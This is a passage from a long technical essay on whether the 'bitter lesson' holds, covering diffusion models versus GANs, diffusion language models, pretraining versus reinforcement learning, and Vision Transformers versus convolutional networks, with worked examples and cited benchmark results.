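Here *x*₀ is the original image, *ε* is random noise with variance 1, and *ᾱ*ₜ is the product of (1 − *β*) over all steps up to *t*. Over the course of the steps, *ᾱ*ₜ falls from almost 1 to about 0.00004, at which point almost nothing of the image is left.

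At step 207, *ᾱ* is about 0.64. If a pixel has the value 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

The network receives the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error,

‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²,

where *ε*_θ is the network's prediction. If it predicts −0.9 for this pixel, the squared error is 0.01, and the original pixel it implies is (−0.2 + 0.54)/0.8, or 0.425. Training repeats this with random images, steps and noise.

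To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000:

*x*ₜ₋₁ = (*x*ₜ − *β*ₜ/√(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*)) / √(1 − *β*ₜ) + *σ*ₜ*z*

The last term adds a little fresh noise, except at the final step. In the example, the prediction moves the pixel from −0.2 to about −0.194, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The steps are small because many images could have produced the same noisy image, and the network's first estimate is a blurry average of them. Predicting again after each small step lets the process gradually settle on one image.

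Diffusion's fixed training objective could plausibly help it scale. The model always learns to predict the noise that the program has just added. A GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that is also changing, and training can collapse if the two get out of balance. It could also help that diffusion lets the user use more compute on each image by taking more steps.

### From small pictures to Transformers

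Researchers usually score image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a trained vision network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. On CIFAR10, Ho and colleagues got an FID of 3.17, against 3.26 for a leading GAN under the same conditions. The simple loss was important, because the FID was 13.51 when they kept the weights that probability theory prescribes for the different noise levels. A few other versions were too unstable to train, so a squared-error loss did not guarantee stability.

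ImageNet was harder. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) first improved the network, a convolutional design called a U-Net that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. It then added *guidance*, in which a separate classifier nudges the image towards the user's chosen class at every sampling step. The table gives the results at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator's range covers.

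| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance, 250 steps | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance, 25 steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Without guidance, diffusion models scored worse on FID than BigGAN-deep, a GAN. Their strength was variety, since BigGAN-deep made convincing pictures but covered much less of the data. Guidance traded some of that variety for realism, a trade that was already possible with GANs.

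*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a Transformer. A separate network, the autoencoder, first compresses each image into a small grid of numbers called a *latent*, and the Transformer treats square patches of the grid as tokens. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens and at least quadruples the compute, but barely changes the number of parameters. Peebles and Xie trained 12 models for 400,000 steps each. The table shows the FID without guidance, followed by the compute for one pass through the network, in billions of FLOP (Gflops).

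| Size | Parameters | Patch width 8 | Patch width 4 | Patch width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33 million | 153.6 (0.4) | 100.4 (1.4) | 68.4 (6.1) |
| Base | 130 million | 122.7 (1.4) | 68.4 (5.6) | 43.5 (23.0) |
| Large | 458 million | 118.9 (5.0) | 45.6 (19.7) | 23.3 (80.7) |
| Extra large | 675 million | 106.4 (7.4) | 43.0 (29.1) | 19.5 (118.6) |

Peebles and Xie concluded that compute, more than parameter count, determines quality. The small model with the finest patches and the base model with medium ones use similar compute and score the same, although the base model has four times as many parameters. But compute was a good guide to quality only when the patches were fine enough. The extra large model with the coarsest patches, of width 8, uses more compute than either of those models and scores far worse, at 106.4.

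Peebles and Xie trained their models with settings taken almost entirely from Dhariwal and Nichol. They did not tune the learning rate, and they saw no sudden jumps in the loss. After 7 million steps, and with guidance, the largest model reached an FID of 2.27, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model. But StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had already reached 2.30, and it did better at 512 by 512 pixels, with 2.41 against 3.04.

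"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" also tested whether extra sampling steps could make up for a smaller network. The large model with 1,000 steps used five times as much compute per image as the extra large one with 128 steps, but its FID was still worse (25.9 against 23.7, where lower is better, on a smaller sample of images). Improving quality by adding steps is useful, but it probably does little to explain why diffusion scaled.

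### GigaGAN

If GANs lost because they could not be made large, a large GAN should fail. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a large GAN called GigaGAN. The first attempt to build it seemed to confirm the theory, because making a standard GAN 5.7 times larger worsened its FID from 29.9 to 34.1, and simply adding attention layers often made training collapse.

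They fixed this with a long series of changes. They replaced the dot product in attention with a distance, which is safer for the discriminator, and selected the convolution filters based on the text prompt. They also penalised images that did not match their captions, judged images at several resolutions, and added losses that used CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text. These changes lowered the FID to 13.7 at 164 million parameters. A model four times as large, trained for much longer, reached 9.2, and they saw no sign that increasing the model's size would stop helping.

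The final system had a billion parameters. The table compares it with other text-to-image models of the time, using Kang and colleagues' figures. Training data and image sizes differ between the models.

| Model | Type | Parameters | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 5.5 billion | 10.39 | not given |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 9.62 | 2.9 |
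| GigaGAN | GAN | 1.0 billion | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 3.0 billion | 7.27 | 9.1 |
| Parti | Autoregressive | 0.75 billion | 10.71 | not given |
| Parti | Autoregressive | 3 billion | 8.10 | 6.4 |
| Parti | Autoregressive | 20 billion | 7.23 | not given |

GigaGAN showed that a GAN could be large and very fast, and it also took less compute to train than Stable Diffusion (4,783 GPU-days against 6,250). But Kang and colleagues admit that its pictures were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and matched the prompts less well, even though its FID was better. This is a reason to distrust small differences in FID throughout this section.

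### Exponent, stability or ease of use?

None of these studies compares diffusion with GANs at several levels of compute, which is the test set out earlier for the weak reading of the bitter lesson. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) fits curves for how a diffusion model's loss falls with model size and data, but a GAN has no comparable loss. The loss of a GAN's generator measures how well the generator fools the current discriminator, so this loss can stay flat while the pictures improve. Diffusion may have had a better scaling exponent than GANs, but there is no good evidence for it.

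Stable training is a better-supported explanation. Autoregressive models, which generate an image token by token as a language model writes text, replaced GANs in large systems at about the same time as diffusion did. They differ from diffusion in most respects but also have a fixed training target. Parti improved steadily as it grew, and its largest version matched Imagen. Kang and colleagues themselves write that both families train stably with simple objectives but generate images slowly. Autoregressive image models remain in use. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, notes that they handle context well but that attention becomes computationally demanding as images need more tokens. Researchers also combine them with diffusion, as in *MAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains such hybrids by reinforcement learning.

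Architecture doesn't explain why GANs lost to diffusion models. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) describes a GAN made entirely of Transformer layers that works on latents, as Peebles and Xie's diffusion model does. But this GAN came three years after their model, and by then most of the large models, data and budgets were devoted to diffusion.

A method that trains without much tuning is easier to use, so ease of use is hard to separate from stability. Such a method also spreads more easily to other fields. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu et al., 2024) lists proteins, materials and weather forecasting among the applications of diffusion models. GANs did not last, even though they were more convenient for people generating images, since GigaGAN was over 20 times faster than Stable Diffusion.

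Stability therefore seems the most likely reason diffusion models lasted. As with better normalisation in language models, this benefit may not show up in a scaling exponent, but a laboratory about to train a model for thousands of GPU-days has good reason to choose the method least likely to fail.

### What remains of the 2020 recipe

*Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion Transformers as a dominant family of image and video generators, and reports that nearly all large models work on latents. Most parts of the original recipe have changed:

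| Part | 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the data | Gaussian noise, at a random level | The same for images, masking for text |
| Loss | Squared error | The same for most image models |
| What the network predicts | The noise | Often a velocity or the clean image |
| Network | U-Net | Transformer |
| Data | Pixels | Latents, with some return to pixels |
| Sampling | 1,000 steps | One or a few in recent research |

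The velocity comes from *flow matching*, a closely related method. In its usual form, it mixes image and noise along a straight line, *x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε* with *t* between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity *ε* − *x*₀ with a squared-error loss. For the pixel in the earlier example, the halfway point is −0.25 and the velocity is −1.5. Given *x*ₜ and *t*, one can calculate the noise or the clean image from the velocity, so predicting velocity changes the target much more than the principle.

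The choice of target still affects how hard the network's task is. Ho and colleagues got worse results when they tried predicting the clean image, but Li and He (2025) argue for returning to that target in *Back to Basics*. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels, while noise fills the whole space, so a network needs more capacity to predict noise. Li and He found that with colour patches 32 pixels wide, which hold 3,072 numbers each, predicting clean images worked well, while predicting noise could fail completely. Their model is a plain Transformer on pixels, without the autoencoder that people had added to save compute.

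Sampling has changed most. Peebles and Xie needed 250 steps for their FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), an improved version of MeanFlow, a method related to flow matching, reaches 1.72 in one step. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports 1.54 in one step and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29, both without copying a slower model. The lowest figure is 1.11, from *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026). This method trains a new model to imitate a trained flow Transformer in a few sampling steps, then improves the new model with adversarial training against a discriminator. Most of the learning happens through regression, before the adversarial stage.

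Some of these methods may be rivals of diffusion rather than versions of it. According to the survey, MeanFlow still removes noise when examined over short intervals, but drifting models show no such progression. If methods like drifting took over, diffusion would have lasted for a time and then been replaced, as hidden Markov models were. So far their best results are on ImageNet, which is much less demanding than commercial video generation.

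### Diffusion for text

Text is the one area where researchers have fitted comparable scaling curves to diffusion models and their main rival, autoregressive models. Gaussian noise suits words poorly, so most diffusion language models mask tokens instead. In training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. To write, the model starts with everything masked and can reveal several tokens at once, while autoregressive models write one at a time.

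An often-quoted result from Nie and colleagues held that diffusion needs 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check it. With the old way of scoring they got 17.8 times. But that method gives only an upper bound on the loss, and it averages over random word orders that the model never uses when it writes. Exact scoring of the same models reduced the gap to 12.8 times. They then changed the design and fitted scaling laws without an irreducible loss:

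| Model | Coefficient | Exponent *γ* | Compute needed, relative to autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 40.95 | 0.0618 | 1× |
| Diffusion over the whole text | 57.87 | 0.0659 | 12.8× |
| Diffusion in blocks of 32 tokens | 55.54 | 0.0654 | 9.6× |
| The same, with a separate encoder | 47.79 | 0.0624 | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 4, with a separate encoder | 45.50 | 0.0627 | 3.0× |

The last column applies at 10^20 FLOP. Nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, which they generate from left to right, using diffusion only inside each block. A block of one token would be ordinary autoregression, so much of the improvement comes from making diffusion more like autoregression.

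The exponents are almost equal, so diffusion's disadvantage is mostly in the coefficient. The curve for whole-text diffusion is slightly steeper and, if extrapolated, would catch up somewhere beyond 10^36 FLOP, but that is too far beyond the data to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues also used one learning rate and one random seed throughout, so small differences between the exponents are not reliable. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, three times the largest budget used in the fit, the gaps for two block designs were close to the predicted ones. Diffusion's advantage is speed. Developers of open models report generating text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy, and commercial developers report up to 10 times.

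Diffusion looked much better when text was scarce. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 200 models on small data sets, repeating the text up to 800 times. With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes over the data, then began to overfit. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. They estimated that the compute needed for diffusion to take the lead grows as the 2.17th power of the number of unique tokens. Their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 3 × 10^30 for 10 trillion, although the second figure is an enormous extrapolation. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover, including in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on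 10 billion tokens of Python code.

Both groups found that adding noise to autoregressive training didn't close the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues nearly closed it by training an autoregressive model on 16 token orders, and concluded that diffusion models benefit from seeing the same text in many orders. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes diffusion's advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that dropout and weight decay can make autoregressive models just as efficient with data.

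The most damaging result for diffusion concerns the baseline, as it did for capsule networks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, noticed that the earlier comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1, too weak to prevent overfitting on repeated text. Here are their losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
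|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The figures for diffusion are upper bounds, so the two methods perform about equally with strong weight decay. Most of diffusion's earlier advantage came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

Masking still seems to help a little. When Xu and colleagues added a second loss on partly masked text to a well-regularised 1.4-billion-parameter autoregressive model, its loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, from 4.015 to 3.805, from replacing random tokens, reversing some texts and sometimes training the model to predict a later token than the next one. However, the baseline had a weight decay of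 only 0.033, so stronger regularisation might have achieved part of this. These techniques are also much easier to adopt than diffusion, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical for now because the field's training and inference software is built around predicting the next token.

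## Does pretraining confirm the bitter lesson?

Nearly every leading language model begins with *pretraining*, long training on general text before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. Many people regard this as the best example of the bitter lesson. Sutton only partly agrees, because he thinks a model trained on human writing relies on human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually outperform it.

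### Labels for free

Most language models pretrain by next-token prediction. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.1 after the first five words has a loss of 2.3 on that token, and one that assigns it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The model also predicts the next token after "The", after "The capital" and so on, and a Transformer can train on all these predictions at once.

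Pretraining needs no human labels, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Each token provides about one training example, so doubling the text doubles the number of examples. The examples vary greatly in difficulty, with some requiring only grammar and others requiring a fact, a sum or the next step of a proof.

Earlier language systems needed human labels at almost every step. A question-answering program might use one component to tag parts of speech, another to parse the grammar and a third to recognise names, and people labelled text to train each one. Translation needed a different architecture and different examples. One pretrained network now does all of these jobs, often from a written instruction alone.

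An early 2026 essay at Econlib gives three pieces of evidence that Sutton was right, one of which is the success of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors over systems that relied on linguistic rules. It adds that people still have to steer these models, for example by rating their answers, which is close to Brooks's point that human design has moved elsewhere. This history favours the weak reading of the lesson, but it is not a measured comparison like the one between Transformers and LSTMs.

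### How big a model, how much text?

With a fixed compute budget, developers have to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then studied how to divide the compute, in work usually called Chinchilla after the model it produced. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), Kaplan and colleagues recommended that model size grow faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same pace.

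Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula that Merrill and colleagues later fitted to hybrid models:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The second term is the error from having too few parameters, *N*, and the third is the error from having too few training tokens, *D*. Training an ordinary Transformer takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so at a fixed compute *C* a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when *αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*, which gives

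*N* ∝ *C*^(*β*/(*α* + *β*)) and *D* ∝ *C*^(*α*/(*α* + *β*)).

If the exponents are equal, model size and data both grow as the square root of compute, so with a hundred times the compute, the model should be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text. With Merrill and colleagues' exponents for the Transformer, 0.252 and 0.213, model size grows as the 0.46 power of compute and data as the 0.54 power, which is close to an even split.

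The 2022 results led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the compute formula gives *C* = 120*N*². For 10^24 FLOP, *N* is √(10^24/120), or about 91 billion parameters, and *D* is about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The rule gives the model size and amount of text that minimize loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users now often train smaller models on far more text. Olmo Hybrid, for example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, about 860 per parameter. Under the rule, the same training compute, roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would have gone to a 46-billion-parameter model and 0.9 trillion tokens. That model would probably have had a lower loss, but it would need over six times as much compute to generate each token.

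### The supply of human text

Under either policy, the amount of text has to keep growing with compute, but the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human text, after adjusting for quality and for how much developers can reuse the same text. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained small models on very large amounts of text.

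By the rule of thumb, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter would have 15 trillion parameters and need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At Olmo Hybrid's ratio, it would have 350 billion parameters and need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fortieth as much. Since the compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, developers who train at Olmo Hybrid's ratio would reach the limit a little over two years earlier.

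If developers ran out of new text, they could continue pretraining for a while by repeating old text. Xu and colleagues showed that stronger weight decay makes repetition much less harmful. But repeated text helps less than new text, so the returns on extra compute would fall.

### Sutton's objection

This limit is central to Sutton's view of language models. In 2025 he told Patel that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, and that they scale "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from experience to be much more scalable and to overtake language models, which would be another case of methods that rely on computation outperforming those that rely on human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made an enormous increase in scale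 possible, but he thinks their reliance on human knowledge will eventually limit them.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose the alternative of training a system on data it generates by acting and observing the results. This data can improve as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They also argue that human ratings limit what a system can discover. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the system never learns of good plans that the expert undervalues. They prefer rewards based on measured results, such as a student's exam marks.

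Sutton's other objection is that pretraining has no goal. He told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, but its training doesn't establish whether that was the right thing to say. He therefore denies that pretraining gives a model real prior knowledge, which in his view must be an initial guess at a truth that experience can check.

Patel replied that a pretrained model gets some answers right, and that this gives later training something to reward. He also thought both sides expected most future compute to go into learning from experience and disagreed only about whether to start from a language model. Sutton accepted that a mathematical problem supplies a goal, but thought learning how the physical world behaves was different.

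The point about early successes is the best reply to Sutton. A program that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton themselves write that the field largely abandoned pure reinforcement learning because it had mastered simulated tasks with clear rewards but not open-ended problems, while human data covered a huge range of tasks.

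Go is Sutton's best precedent. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without them. But a learner gets a useful signal from its first game of Go, because one player wins even when both move at random, and nobody has found an equivalent signal for writing a legal brief.

Whether human text counts as built-in knowledge depends on why building knowledge in is a problem. Sutton's essay objected that it complicates methods and makes them less able to use computation, but text does neither. The same method can be applied to other data. Shen and colleagues pretrained a standard language-model architecture on chess moves instead of words, with the same objective and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Text does resemble hand-built features in that people have to supply it. Pretraining may therefore level off as the strong reading predicts, but the cause would be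 a shortage of data rather than knowledge interfering with learning.

Synthetic data, which developers generate with models or simulators, might extend the supply. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on it was "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny and wrong in places. Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with him in 2026, added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, asked why developers could not use a loss curve to decide, and pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and keep correcting them.

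Javed complained that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it. He did not object to pretraining, however much of it developers do. Sutton also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that future robots would start from a copy of an earlier robot's knowledge. By 2026, then, the two objected less to giving a system knowledge at the start than to stopping its learning afterward.

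### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers already combine pretraining with reinforcement learning. After pretraining, a model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a checker scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. If this stage scales well, pretraining could become the smaller part of training.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how it scales. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

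*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*∞ − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*½/*C*)^*k*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, *R*∞ is the ceiling, *C*½ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with *k* = 2 and *C*½ = 5,000 GPU-hours. Its pass rate is 0.46 after 5,000 hours, 0.55 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 20,000. Doubling the compute again adds little more than 0.01.

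In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Any such curve has to flatten, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. More importantly, different training recipes flattened at different pass rates. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it made little difference to this model once they had combined it with their other improvements. Runs with larger batches or longer answers had lower pass rates at first but higher ones by the end. Khatri and colleagues present such reversals as an example of the bitter lesson within reinforcement learning.

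The pretrained model also mattered a great deal. A large mixture-of-experts model outperformed a dense 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise reports that scaling in reinforcement learning depends on how the base model interacts with the problems it trains on, as well as on total compute.

Shen and colleagues measured this dependence directly, using chess because they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, this formula described the results:

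*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *D*) · (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *C* is the compute for reinforcement learning, and *C*ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function *f* gives the pass rate at *C*ref, which rises as the pretraining loss falls. The rank correlation between pass rate and loss had an absolute value of 0.99 at the highest reference compute. The function *g* gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in *C*, which rises mainly with the number of pretraining tokens. Better pretraining therefore raised a model's pass rate at *C*ref and made it improve faster as *C* grew.

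The best division of compute changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pretrained model, helped little. These are small models of one game, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

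### New abilities or better habits?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it already knows more reliably, then pretraining limits what the model can do. One test is to let a model attempt each problem a thousand times, because a single attempt measures reliability and many attempts come closer to measuring everything the model can solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran this test on Qwen and Gemma models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Most often, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task at which the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, both rose, the first from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34.0% to 51.0%.

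They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of strategies the Qwen model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may have been new, but the base model may also have used them too rarely to show up in 16 attempts. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that the model had rated below 5%, but on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong moves. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a rare success into a common one, which is very useful, but there is only weak evidence that it goes far beyond what the pretrained model could already do.

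Its forecasts are also less reliable than those for pretraining. Cheng and colleagues extended two training runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit their forecasts. The predictions held up well in mathematics, which both models had trained on, and less well in programming and planning. One model kept improving linearly with the logarithm of compute, while the other began to level off.

Learning from experience can scale without any human data in suitable settings. Zheng and colleagues trained agents from scratch in two video games and rated them by comparing their scores in the same game levels, much as chess ratings compare players. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. When the fitted trend was extended to 100 times the compute used for fitting, its forecast was only about 80 points too high in each game. In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, their largest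 agent saw 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion and scored 54.0%, against a previous best of 20.6%. A simulator can easily supply that much experience. But a smaller agent temporarily overtook a larger one in Craftax, apparently because the agents were giving up one skill for another, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law fits every environment.

### Engine or starting point?

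Pretraining meets the five-year standard for endurance. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and reinforcement learning for language models still starts from a pretrained network. Whether pretraining remains the most important stage depends on how compute is divided between the two. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. If pretraining compute stayed constant, two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's figure would bring reinforcement learning to 3.75 times the compute of pretraining.

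Pretraining has continued to improve. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said in April that its Muse Spark model could match the earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, thanks to improvements in areas including architecture, optimisation and data curation. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the stages, so it is hard to know which stage uses more in the newest models.

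Pretraining will most likely last as a starting point while its share of compute falls. Sutton would then be right about where most of the learning happens, but wrong that human text is a bad place to begin. He would be right about both if a system learned open-ended language tasks without human text and overtook pretrained models as compute grew, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo. The experiments in games show that learning from scratch can scale, but not how such a system would get its first rewards in language.

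## When does built-in structure keep its advantage at large scale?

Images and molecules provide a better test than language of whether built-in knowledge still helps as compute grows. For both, researchers have trained networks with and without particular assumptions on the same task. Language model architectures contain too little built-in knowledge to be a good test.

Their results bear on whether some assumptions are safe at any scale because they exclude only wrong answers, a question that came up earlier with convolution. One hypothesis is that exact, permanent facts about a problem keep helping, while guesses about how to solve it stop helping once there is enough data. The capsule network's assumption that each part belongs to one whole was a guess of this kind that failed.

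### Images without convolution

Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions are good approximations but not exact. Distant parts of a photograph can belong to one object, and blue at the top is more likely to be sky than blue at the bottom.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which drops most of these assumptions. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector using a shared matrix, adds a learned vector for the patch's position, and passes the sequence to an ordinary Transformer. The position vectors initially contained no information about which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the early layers attended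 mainly to nearby patches, much as a convolution does.

Vision Transformers needed a lot of data to learn the structure that is built into convolutional networks. They did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on a private Google collection of 303 million. When trained on subsets of that collection, a Vision Transformer did much worse than a small ResNet of about the same speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

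With plentiful data, Vision Transformers needed only a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average performance on five data sets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a convolutional network processed the image before the Transformer. The hybrids slightly outperformed Vision Transformers at small compute budgets, but this advantage vanished in larger models. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

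Three years later, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many comparisons had used weak convolutional baselines, usually the original ResNet, and that the strongest Vision Transformers had also been trained with far more compute. They pretrained NFNet, a purely convolutional design from about the same time as the first Vision Transformers, on roughly 4 billion labelled images. Its loss fell as a power law in compute. The table compares the largest NFNet with published Vision Transformers after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues estimated the Transformers' training times for the same type of chip.

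| Model | Type | Pretraining (chip core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

An extra form of data augmentation during fine-tuning raised NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The comparison slightly favours NFNet, because its code ran better on this type of chip than on others. It also shows a tie at only one level of compute, because Smith and colleagues did not fit a matching curve for Transformers.

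Smith and colleagues think their result supports the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result is evidence against the strong reading of the lesson, which predicts that the design with more built-in knowledge will level off and fall behind. At this scale, convolution's assumptions seem to have become unnecessary but not harmful.

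Vision Transformers have become the usual choice anyway. Meta's DINOv3, a leading general-purpose vision model from 2025, is a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters, although Meta also used it to train smaller convolutional networks. Diffusion models have also largely moved from convolutional U-Nets to Transformers. A tie in accuracy can't explain this preference, but Smith and colleagues mention the practical advantage that Transformers can use the same components for both images and text.

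Convolution dominated computer vision for almost a decade, so it still meets the five-year standard for endurance. The Vision Transformer also uses it in its first step, because applying the same matrix to every patch is a convolution whose filter moves a whole patch at a time.

### A rotated molecule

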